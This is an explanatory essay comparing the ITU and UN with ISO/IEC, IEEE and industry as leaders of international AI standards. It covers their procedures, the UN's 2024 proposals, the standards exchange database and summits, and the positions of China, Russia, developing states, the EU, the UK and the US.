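# Who should lead international AI standards: the UN's ITU, or ISO/IEC and industry?

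## The standards bodies and the UN's 2024 proposal

An AI standard is an agreed technical document that defines terms, requirements, tests or management practices for AI systems. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract obliges them to. Several international organisations write these standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for digital technologies, with 194 member states; its standards arm is called ITU-T. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental, and each has national standards bodies as members, one per country. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards come from individuals and companies.

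Governments disagree about which of these should lead on AI. China, Russia and many developing states want a larger role for the UN and the ITU. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and most large firms prefer ISO/IEC, IEEE and similar bodies. People on both sides describe this as a choice between multilateral decisions, in which each state has a vote, and multistakeholder ones, in which companies, experts and civil society take part alongside governments. The bodies' rules fit those labels only loosely.

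### A voluntary document, and how it comes to bind

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or uses. A hospital group that adopts it has to name who is accountable for its AI systems, assess each system's risks, separately assess each system's potential effects on patients and other people, keep records, audit itself and fix any problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the hospital group has to justify leaving any of them out. The standard does not specify how accurate a diagnostic model must be, so the hospital group could comply fully and still run a mediocre model, though it would be more likely to know that the model was mediocre.

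Compliance is voluntary, and pressure to comply usually comes first through certification and purchasing. An outside auditor can check the hospital against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate (ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify anyone). The IEEE Standards Association has its own certification programme for ethical criteria, *IEEE CertifAIEd™*. Once certificates exist, a ministry or a bank can require one from its suppliers, and a supplier that then stops meeting the standard is in breach of contract.

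Legislators can also cite a standard in law. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the frameworks for judging a company's risk programme. The EU goes further. Once its Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows that standard is presumed to comply with the law. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) lists clearer liability after an accident among the benefits of standards. This is plausible, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will look for some outside benchmark.

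The last route is through trade law, where it matters who wrote the standard. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard where one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. A regulation that follows the standard for a legitimate purpose such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted. A government that departs from the standard may have to defend its choice before a WTO panel.

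The agreement has no closed list of bodies whose standards count as international. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, ruling on American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, refused to treat one standard as international because the organisation behind it was not open to every WTO member. ISO, IEC and the ITU easily meet that requirement, and EU law names only those three as international standardisation bodies. The United States has long held that any body with sufficiently open and consensus-based procedures qualifies, which would include IEEE. However, the agreement covers goods, and it is much less clear how far it applies to an AI model that a company sells as an online service.

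### Who proposes, drafts, votes and pays

ITU-T does its work in study groups. Proposals come from member states and from companies and universities that pay to join, and experts from the same membership draft the texts. When a study group considers a text mature, it gives its "consent", and the draft goes online for a four-week "last call". If no one raises more than editorial corrections, the text becomes an ITU-T Recommendation without a vote. ITU's *Standards approval* puts the average time for approval, which does not include drafting, at two months, compared with around four years for approval and publication until the mid-1990s.

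If a draft receives substantive comments, it goes back to the experts, and then to either a three-week additional review or the next study group meeting. At that meeting, members first seek unopposed agreement. If they fail, the draft Recommendation passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it, under the rules set out in a working draft by ITU (2023). Companies may object, and their governments should consult them, but only member states' objections count in the final decision.

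A single government can also declare that a text has policy or regulatory implications, which moves the text from the fast track to an older procedure in which member states decide. This could matter a good deal for a Recommendation on facial recognition, though it rarely does for one on optical fibre. A newer edition of the rules, which ITU (2024) lists as in force, left the approval process unchanged.

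ISO and IEC write their general AI standards in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). It dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat (ANSI, *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards*, 2026). A new project typically starts with a proposal from a national body, and it goes ahead only if enough of the participating countries vote for it and several promise to provide experts. Those experts, most of them employees of companies, universities or agencies, draft the text in working groups. National bodies then vote on the draft, with one vote per country. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

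ISO and IEC also count votes by country, but national standards bodies cast them, and not all of these are part of government. The US member, ANSI, is a private non-profit organisation and the British member is a company with a royal charter, while the Chinese and South Korean members are government agencies. A firm that wants to influence the outcome joins its national body's committee and argues there first. On paper, the system has wide reach, since ISO has 170 member bodies, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

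IEEE has no national layer. A sponsoring committee submits a project request, IEEE's standards board approves it, and a working group drafts the standard. Some working groups consist of individuals and others of organisations with one vote each. A separate balloting group then votes on the draft. At least three-quarters of its members must return a ballot, and three-quarters of the yes-or-no votes must be yes. The standards board checks that the group followed the procedure and gives final approval.

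| | ITU-T | ISO/IEC (SC 42) | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | States, member companies, universities | Mainly national standards bodies | A sponsoring committee, often at the request of companies or experts |
| Who drafts | Experts from the membership | Experts whom national bodies nominate | Individuals or organisations in a working group |
| Who decides | All members by silence; states if a dispute persists | National bodies, one vote per country | A balloting group, then the standards board |
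| Who pays | States and fee-paying members | National bodies' dues, sales, experts' employers | Members' fees, sales, participants' employers |
| Who may read the result | Anyone, free | Buyers, with some free texts | Buyers, with several AI ethics standards free |

The fees are considerable for small organisations. ITU charges a company CHF 31,800 a year for full membership of ITU-T and CHF 10,600 for associate status, with lower rates for some applicants from developing countries. Universities pay CHF 3,975. ITU's *Membership categories* limits associates to one study group. At ISO and IEC, the larger burden is usually time, because employers have to spare their experts for years of meetings. A start-up can read every ITU-T Recommendation for free but has to pay for ISO/IEC 42001.

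### What the UN's advisory body asked for

In October 2023 the UN formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), found that AI governance generally had gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. On representation, it reported that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had joined them all.

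The seven initiatives behind that figure were political texts and processes, such as the G7 ministers' statement and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, so it doesn't show which countries take part in standards bodies. A country absent from all seven may well have a member in ISO and almost certainly has a seat at the ITU, though neither guarantees that it sends anyone to the meetings on AI.

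The experts also criticised the standards themselves. They counted 117 AI standards from the ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, and thought the growth incoherent. The bodies had not agreed on what words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" meant, and often had no agreed way to measure them. Some standards covered narrow technical checks and others ethical principles, with little connecting the two. Few agreed standards dealt with AI's energy use, and the bodies left human rights considerations out of the drafting process, a criticism they had all faced before. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, had told the group that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

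The proposed remedy was an "AI standards exchange" that would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, debate and evaluate the standards and the processes for creating them, and identify where new standards are needed. Its participants would come from national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and a new international scientific panel on AI; governments are not listed as a separate group. A proposed AI office in the UN Secretariat, near the Secretary-General, would support the work.

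The UN advisory body described the UN's role as a clearing house and said it was not proposing that the UN add to the number of standards. It did not ask for the ITU to write the world's AI standards or to lead the other bodies. It suggested that the ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE "could jointly lead" a first AI standards summit, if they agreed, with yearly meetings afterwards. The UN human rights office, the International Labour Organization, the WTO, UNESCO and others would also take part.

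The experts recommended coordination, but supporters of a stronger UN role could use parts of the proposal in a later argument. The experts wrote that they did not "presently" propose more than a forum for "discussing and agreeing on standards", and agreeing on standards goes further than listing them. They added that formal safety standards could give any future international agency a basis for monitoring and verification.

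### What governments adopted, and what the bodies built

That same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. It commits them to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both taken almost directly from the experts' proposals, but it leaves out the standards exchange. Paragraph 58, available in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, only calls on standards bodies to collaborate in promoting interoperable AI standards "that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". It names no lead body and creates no institution. The next two paragraphs, which the ITU often cites alongside it, concern linguistic diversity and training partnerships.

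The idea of an AI standards exchange came from an expert panel, but ITU has since written that the Compact proposed it. The mistake matters in this dispute because it gives the panel's idea the authority of an agreement among governments.

The standards bodies still moved quickly. In October 2024 the ITU, with ISO and IEC as partners, held the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi, alongside its four-yearly standards assembly. The three organisations, which already worked together through the World Standards Cooperation, proposed a shared database at the summit. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) reported that they also announced a second summit in direct response to the UN's call. IEEE, which the advisory body had wanted as a joint leader, was not among the organisers of either summit.

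The AI Standards Exchange Database opened on 11 July 2025 with just over 700 entries from the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870. Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standards secretariat, reports in *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026) that two regional and national telecommunications bodies, ETSI in Europe and TTA in South Korea, had joined by July 2026. These totals are not comparable with the advisory body's count of 117 because the database includes drafts, technical reports and guides.

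Users can filter the entries by industry, application and the human activity that the AI takes over. Each entry has a title, abstract, status and link. The text of the standard stays with its publisher, who may charge for it. According to the database's FAQ, quoted at the launch by Price (2025) in *Research Tools*, each standards body enters and updates its own records through a contact person. The ITU runs the platform and planned a coordination committee of the contributing bodies. The British-based AI Standards Hub already had a similar catalogue, the *Standards Database*, which lists more than 500 AI standards. The advisory body had named the Hub as an effort to build on.

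The database covers half of the first of the proposed exchange's three functions. It is a register of standards, but its published scheme has no field for definitions, so a regulator who wants to know how ISO's definition of "transparency" differs from IEEE's must open both documents and compare them. It also does not evaluate standards, so a weak standard gets the same kind of entry as a strong one. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the heads of the standards bodies at the launch that their usual development cycle was "not fit for purpose" for AI, and asked for regular meetings to discuss how standards work in practice and to reduce overlap. Such meetings would be close to the exchange's second function, and his request suggests he did not think the database supplied it.

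The summits come closer to providing a place for debate. The second took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO had expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 from 49, roughly a quarter of the ITU's member states. Civil society and companies attended, as the advisory body had wanted. But participants can hardly examine hundreds of documents in two days.

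On the first day ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement, with four commitments:

1. to bring "socio-technical" questions, meaning how AI interacts with people, organisations and society, into the development of standards;
2. to deepen understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other;
3. to strengthen an inclusive multistakeholder community that develops and applies AI standards;
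4. to work with the public and private sectors on training and capacity building.

The first two address complaints from the 2024 report fairly directly. None of the four has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success, and "deepen the understanding" is a modest goal for organisations that could have promised, for example, a human rights review of each new AI standard.

The ITU ended up with a somewhat larger role than the advisory body had outlined, though this gives it no say over what ISO, IEC or IEEE write. The ITU hosts the database, which the experts had expected an office close to the Secretary-General to support, and it helped organise both summits. The database's planned committee includes only standards bodies, while the exchange was also meant to include companies, civil society groups and scientists.

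## The case for a leading role for the ITU and the UN

Nearly every country belongs to the ITU, a UN agency, and each has one vote at its conferences. ITU-T Recommendations are free to read, and the agency trains officials from countries that have few AI engineers. For these reasons, its supporters think it has a better claim to set standards for everyone than bodies that draw their experts mainly from rich countries and large firms.

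Trade law strengthens the argument. Suppose a health ministry in a small, poor country wants to regulate scanners that use AI to read their own images. WTO rules push it to base the regulation on the relevant international standard, if there is one. If the country has nobody on SC 42, foreign engineers will have written that standard without its advice, and the ministry may have to buy a copy to find out what it requires. If the ITU wrote the standard, the government could object to the draft and, with one other state's support at the deciding meeting, block it. This argument works even if ITU standards are not technically better, provided the government sends someone to the meeting.

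### How the ITU moved into AI

The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in June 2017. That November, one of its study groups set up a focus group on machine learning in 5G networks. Focus groups are temporary and admit people whose organisations don't belong to the ITU. They cannot approve standards, but a study group may turn their reports into Recommendations. In 2019, the 5G group's work led to Recommendation Y.3172, which describes how machine-learning components fit into a mobile network. From 2018, the ITU and the World Health Organization ran a second focus group on ways to test medical AI.

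The summit has grown a great deal since then. The 2025 edition, together with a UN digital development meeting held alongside it, drew over 11,000 people from 169 countries, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The document, which the Secretary-General submitted to ITU's Council in March 2026, also reports over 470 "AI standards and related publications in development or published", the figure ITU's supporters are most likely to cite.

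That wording covers unfinished drafts and documents that are not standards at all. A few months earlier, ITU (2025) used the same number for "AI standards" alone, published or in development, in a paper for a UN commission on science and technology. Neither document gives a separate total for finished Recommendations, so the 470 is not comparable with another body's count of published standards.

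The Council document also describes what ITU-T's study groups are working on:

| Study group | Field | Examples of its AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Network operation | Toolkits for adding machine learning to 5G and for managing networks with AI |
| 5 | Environment | A standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems |
| 11 | Signalling and testing | AI tools for testing networks; metrics for monitoring machine learning |
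| 12 | Service quality | Machine-learning models that predict speech quality |
| 13 | Future networks | Load balancing; communication between AI agents; a benchmark for generative AI in telecoms |
| 17 | Security | Threats to AI agents; trust frameworks; agents' identities |
| 20 | Cities | AI for smart cities and communities |
| 21 | Multimedia | Image coding with neural networks; robots and other "embodied" AI |

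Most of this work concerns the use of AI in some part of communications. Study Group 21 has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, about a third of the total if the ITU's count is complete. JPEG AI, a project it shares with ISO and IEC, uses a neural network to compress images, and a common standard lets a picture compressed on one phone open on another. This is useful, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a bank's credit model treats applicants fairly. The ITU's radio arm has a similar focus, covering the use of AI in monitoring the radio spectrum, predicting how signals travel, and broadcasting.

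A smaller part of the catalogue deals with AI in general, and Study Group 17's work on agents is probably the best example. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as placing an order. Before a shop's computer accepts that order, it needs a way to check who owns the agent, what the owner has authorised, and whether an attacker has taken control. A shared method for this would matter to almost every business that sells online. Study Group 5's environmental standard is also general and addresses the UN advisory body's complaint that few agreed standards dealt with AI's energy use.

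The catalogue is therefore much stronger support for a leading ITU role in networks and multimedia than for one across all of AI. The Council document describes nothing comparable to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that an ordinary company or hospital can adopt.

### What the ITU claims for itself

The ITU claims less for itself on standards than some of its supporters claim for it. It says it leads AI for Good, with over 50 UN partners, but on standards it emphasises joint work with ISO and IEC, including the AI Standards Exchange Database, the summits and two papers on detecting deepfakes. The Council document lists "convening platform" among the strategic functions this work serves, and in that document the ITU claims no authority over the standards other bodies write.

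ITU uses its strongest wording in the 2025 paper, where it refers to its "recognized role in establishing trusted AI standards" and cites Resolution 101, which member states adopted at its standards assembly in New Delhi in 2024. However, that resolution's title limits it to AI "in support of" telecommunications and information and communication technologies. The title of Resolution 214, adopted in 2022 for the agency as a whole, also ties AI to those technologies. How much of AI this covers is debatable, and governments argued about it in Doha in November 2026.

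The ITU has a firmer position in the UN's wider work on AI. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office form the joint secretariat of the two processes promised in the Global Digital Compact. One is a scientific panel that assesses research on AI, and the other is a global dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the 2025 resolution that created both. Neither process writes technical standards, but running them puts ITU staff in regular contact with the ministries that decide AI policy.

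The ITU also offers help to many countries, but not much to each. Its project closest to standards work, which Japan funds, held workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia in 2025 and trained 253 people from 16 member states, or about 16 per state. A separate course on AI governance, in which officials draft five-year plans for their countries, opened in Geneva that October with participants from 33 countries.

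The larger programmes teach general skills or help countries to use AI. The AI Skills Coalition aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, and a project in Lesotho is building an open-source advice service for small farmers. Both may well do more good than another standards workshop, but a short course doesn't give an official the years of practice or the travel budget needed to argue over a draft in Study Group 17. Several of the projects rely on donors such as Japan, South Korea and Google's philanthropic arm, and the ITU secretariat has asked the Council for more money.

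### China's call for UN-centred governance

China's government set out its position in the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), published at the World AI Conference in July 2025. In point 11, the government calls for the UN to be "the main channel" and for a "multilateral global digital governance system" that respects national sovereignty and differences in development. It also supports the scientific panel and the global dialogue.

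Point 8, on standards, is quite different. There China supports the role of "international standards organizations such as" the ITU, ISO and IEC, without ranking them, and emphasises industry's part in speeding up technical standards for security and ethics. It does not mention IEEE, although "such as" leaves room for it. Elsewhere in the plan, China asks for shared standards on AI's energy and water use and a unified system of standards for computing power, but assigns neither to a particular body. In point 13, it even endorses a "multi-stakeholder governance model" that includes companies and researchers.

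China asks for governments to settle the politics of AI at the UN, and for technical standards to keep coming from the ITU, ISO and IEC together, so the plan doesn't support the claim that China wants the ITU to take over AI standards. Its regulators have good reason to want this arrangement. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the State Administration for Market Regulation's count of 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors such as manufacturing and smart cities. Xinhua gives no breakdown by standards body, but the same regulator oversees China's membership of ISO and IEC, so many of the 78 are probably ISO or IEC standards.

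China repeated the political half of this position twice in 2026. In a June white paper, it called for a global AI governance framework under the UN and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, TRT World reported. In October, it hosted a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, near Beijing. Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and organisations attended (Hu, 2026, *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*).

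Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, describes the Xiong'an Vision, which dates from the same month, as a call for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation, so that developing countries get access to advanced AI and a voice in the rules. Mills mentions no standards body in connection with it, so on that description the Vision adds nothing to the 2025 plan's list of the ITU, ISO and IEC.

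China's own proposed cooperation organisation will compete with the UN as "the main channel" if it takes on the work of the UN processes. Mills describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, particularly for the Global South, which is much of what those processes are meant to do.

### What developing states ask for

Developing countries have more at stake in the membership argument than China, which can staff any committee it likes. Their complaint is best illustrated by the UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the seven AI initiatives it examined. Only the G7 members had joined all seven. Any UN member can join the ITU, whereas a government cannot join the G7 just by deciding to.

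But ISO is also open to poor countries, so the finding is a better argument against leaving AI to the G7 than against leaving standards to ISO. It does explain why so many governments want to discuss AI at the UN. In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised the subject, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told them that AI governance must be "attentive to the needs of developing countries".

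The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of 134 developing countries that usually negotiates alongside China, has focused on access to technology. At its 2023 summit in Havana, it objected to technological monopolies and asked for fair conditions for scientific development. On standards, developing countries have most persistently asked for help to take part. In 2004 the ITU's members adopted a resolution on closing the "standardization gap" between developed and developing countries, and they have renewed it since. The resolution covers fellowships, training, and guidance on putting Recommendations into practice.

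At the 2026 ITU Council, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria submitted a paper on the cost of strengthening the agency's regional offices (listed in ITU, 2026). The ITU can meet such requests without taking work away from ISO or IEC. A developing country might still prefer the ITU to lead because it already has a diplomatic mission, a vote and some hope of a fellowship there. But a government's request for training and travel money does not imply that it wants the ITU to write the standard on AI risk management.

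### Russia's position and the Second Committee vote

Russia has wanted a wider remit for the ITU for many years, mainly over the internet. In a joint statement in February 2022, Russia and China said they were interested in greater ITU participation in internet governance. Russia continued the effort at the 2026 Council, where it proposed revising the resolution on the ITU's role in UN digital development goals. It also submitted a paper on improving the Council's working group on internet policy, which only governments can join. A third paper, on matching the ITU's resources better to "the purposes of the Union", could mean cuts as easily as expansion. None of the three papers has AI in its title.

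Other states are pressing in a similar direction. Saudi Arabia and six other states submitted a paper on the internet working group, and Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa proposed reviewing the ITU's treaty on international telecommunications in response to "new trends and emerging issues". When governments last revised that treaty, in Dubai in 2012, the United States, the United Kingdom and many others refused to sign.

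In late November 2026 Russia brought a draft on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to UN figures given in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions.

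The draft dealt with civilian AI and supported the scientific panel and the global dialogue. It affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN in international discussion of AI, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also covered technology transfer, digital sovereignty, and cultural and linguistic diversity, and required respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

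Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, said the supporting countries wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations", as translated in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico also voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

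Several opponents objected to how Russia had handled the draft. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks on the substance of that process had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Russia replied that it had removed the most disputed passages and had not created a duplicate process.

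Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second global dialogue. In this case, a UN process had failed to solve the same participation problem.

Chumakov also claimed, РАПСИ reported, that some states had opposed prioritizing help for developing countries. This is hard to accept as a general explanation, because in 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese-led resolution on that kind of help, with more than 140 co-sponsors including the United States, according to the South China Morning Post. American policy has hardened since. During the Assembly's 2025–26 session, the US representative called the scientific panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record. The EU's stated objections in November were much narrower.

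Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. The G77 has 134 members, so even if every yes vote came from the group, more than 50 members did not support the draft. Paraguay, a G77 member, voted against it.

Mills presents the result as a split over "international AI rulemaking authority", which overstates what was at issue. The draft concerned the UN's role in bringing governments together to discuss AI and did not assign any standards work to the ITU. A country could vote for it and still want ISO and IEC to keep writing AI standards, as China says it does. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Adoption would not change who writes AI standards, because Assembly resolutions do not bind states on matters like this and the ITU takes its mandate from its own members' conferences.

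## The case for ISO/IEC, IEEE and industry

Supporters of ISO/IEC, IEEE and industry groups point out that most of the engineers who know how AI systems fail work for the companies that build or use them. They argue that people who have tested a medical model should write the standard for testing one, and that few ministries employ such people. They also think a standard should succeed because people find it useful, regardless of who published it. And they expect votes by states to turn technical questions into diplomatic bargaining, in which a government might give way on a text about facial recognition to win support for its satellites.

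Supporters of industry-led standards often cite the early internet. In the 1980s ISO and an ITU committee developed a family of network protocols called OSI, and the US government ordered its agencies to buy products that supported it. Universities and engineers were already using TCP/IP, a rival family from American defence research. TCP/IP worked and spread, and by the mid-1990s the government had dropped the OSI requirement. In 2012 IEEE and four internet organisations signed a set of principles called OpenStand, under which the market decides whether a standard succeeds. The example is awkward for ISO, though, because it developed OSI with the ITU.

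Companies' expertise is a good reason to involve their engineers in writing standards, but a weaker reason to keep governments out of the final decision. ITU-T already lets companies draft standards. Companies also have a stake in what the standards require. An engineer whose employer sells hiring software knows a lot about how such software goes wrong, but is unlikely to propose a pass mark that the employer's product would miss.

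### SC 42's standards and who uses them

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, first met in Beijing in April 2018. More than 35 countries now take part with a vote and over 20 others observe, so the voting countries amount to roughly a fifth of the ITU's membership. The committee has published dozens of documents. Five of them show how the programme fits together:

| Standard | Year | Content | Can an auditor certify a company against it? |
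|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Definitions of AI terms and concepts | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Requirements for firms that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | No; accreditation bodies use it to check the auditors |

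A bank with a credit-scoring model could take its vocabulary from the first standard in the table, use the second to work out what might go wrong, use ISO/IEC 42005 to consider the effects on loan applicants, and ask an auditor to check its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The last standard in the table exists because a certificate is worth little if the auditor doesn't understand AI.

Large companies have obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft obtained one for its Copilot assistant the same year. National standards bodies in Australia, India, Japan and China have adopted the text as a national standard, which makes it easier for a ministry or state-owned company to ask for it in a contract.

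This is the best evidence on this side of the dispute, since the ITU has no general AI standard with comparable use. But it is evidence of adoption and gives little indication of whether the AI got any safer. A company chooses which of its services the certificate will cover. Firms that sell to banks and governments also have the most to gain from a certificate, so a list of famous names is weak evidence of how ordinary companies behave.

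### IEEE and the large firms

IEEE's best-known work on AI is a series of standards on ethics in design. The first, IEEE 7000 (2021), sets out a process for engineers to identify the values of the people a system affects and turn them into requirements they can trace through the design. ISO and IEC republished it in 2022 as a joint standard. Individuals and companies had written it without any national vote, yet it became an international standard in the strictest sense, so how a standard originates may matter less than governments suppose.

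Some firms skip the formal bodies. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google had adopted it by the following spring, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The ITU's study groups were still working on how AI agents should communicate and prove their identity.

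The protocol was developed quickly, and as a result its first version had no standard way to check what a user had authorised. Developers added one about four months later. Study Group 17, the ITU's security group, would have raised this sort of problem at the start, but it might have taken years to settle it. By then, developers would have built many incompatible connectors.

The same industry works with the ITU when it suits both sides. IEEE supplies records to the AI Standards Exchange Database. The US Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2025) endorsed the ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, for a second term and praised her work on global standards and public-private collaboration. USCIB, an American business lobby, actively supported her first election in 2022 while opposing any change to the ITU's resolution on internet-based networks. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's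 domain names, has joined the ITU's development arm as one of roughly 900 non-government members, according to *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026). Telecoms and satellite companies need an agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits, so they can want the ITU to do that well while opposing any expansion of its responsibilities.

### The EU's harmonised standards

The EU shares the preference for ISO and IEC over the ITU, but it doesn't leave AI standards to the market. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these duties are general, such as reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone has to translate them into requirements a company can test. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission asked CEN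 and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

EU law reserves harmonised standards for the European standards organisations. That alone would not stop the EU from using ISO/IEC texts, because CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt an international standard unchanged. They have done so with SC 42's terminology and its risk guidance. (The Act's own definition of an AI system follows the OECD's wording instead, so a European company now has two official definitions to work with.)

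The standards' content is a bigger problem, because ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk guidance let an organisation decide how much risk to accept in light of its own objectives. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it applies to each high-risk system separately. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 faithfully and still accept a risk that the Act doesn't allow. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out this mismatch in 2024. CEN-CENELEC's joint AI committee is therefore writing its own standards on risk management and quality management.

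The EU has also acted against company influence in its own system. In 2022 the Commission complained that multinationals had acquired more votes in some standards work than the bodies representing everyone else. EU legislators then required that national standards bodies take the main decisions on any standard the Commission requests. Developing states make a similar argument for the ITU, but with governments in the role that the EU gives to national standards bodies.

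The Commission's deadline for the standards was April 2025, but the work is running about a year and a half late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission also has to assess each standard before it can be cited in the Official Journal. The Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, largely because the standards were missing, the Commission proposed delaying those duties until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

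This case counts against the argument that expert bodies are quicker than the UN. But the Commission gave the European committee a much harder job than SC 42 gave itself, because a vague harmonised standard could give a dangerous product legal cover. The Act also lets the Commission, a public authority, write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations fail.

### The UK's AI Standards Hub

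The United Kingdom has no general AI law like the EU's and relies mostly on existing regulators. It wants standards mainly to give regulators in different fields, such as medicine and finance, shared methods they can refer to. In October 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory launched the AI Standards Hub with government support. The Hub keeps a catalogue of standards, offers training, research and events, and explains how outsiders can comment on draft standards.

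This gives "multistakeholder" a practical meaning. A patients' group can find out that SC 42 is drafting a standard on impact assessment, learn what the draft would require, and send comments through BSI. But the Hub has no vote in ISO or IEC, where BSI votes for Britain, and the patients' group still has to find someone with the time to sit on BSI's committee.

### The United States

The American government wants the private sector to lead and distrusts most international work on AI governance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that too many of the AI frameworks proposed by bodies including the ITU, the UN, the OECD and the G7 favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also said Chinese companies had influenced some of them in order to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance. It proposed using the American position in diplomatic and standards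 bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025).

Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* noted that the Trump White House, unlike the Biden administration, had not endorsed the multistakeholder model. American officials do defend what Arielle Roth, head of the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, calls a "private sector-led model". The difference matters to civil society groups because a private-sector model includes no specific commitments to them.

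Roth's (2026) main worry about the ITU is that it could come to regulate the internet. In a February speech, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at The Media Institute*, she warned against turning the agency into a centralized "internet regulator" and described American efforts to resist its "mission creep". She wanted more Americans in 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile network specifications, because the countries that take part set the priorities. She also attacked the online safety and media laws of the EU, the UK, Canada and Australia, which the United States needs as allies on standards.

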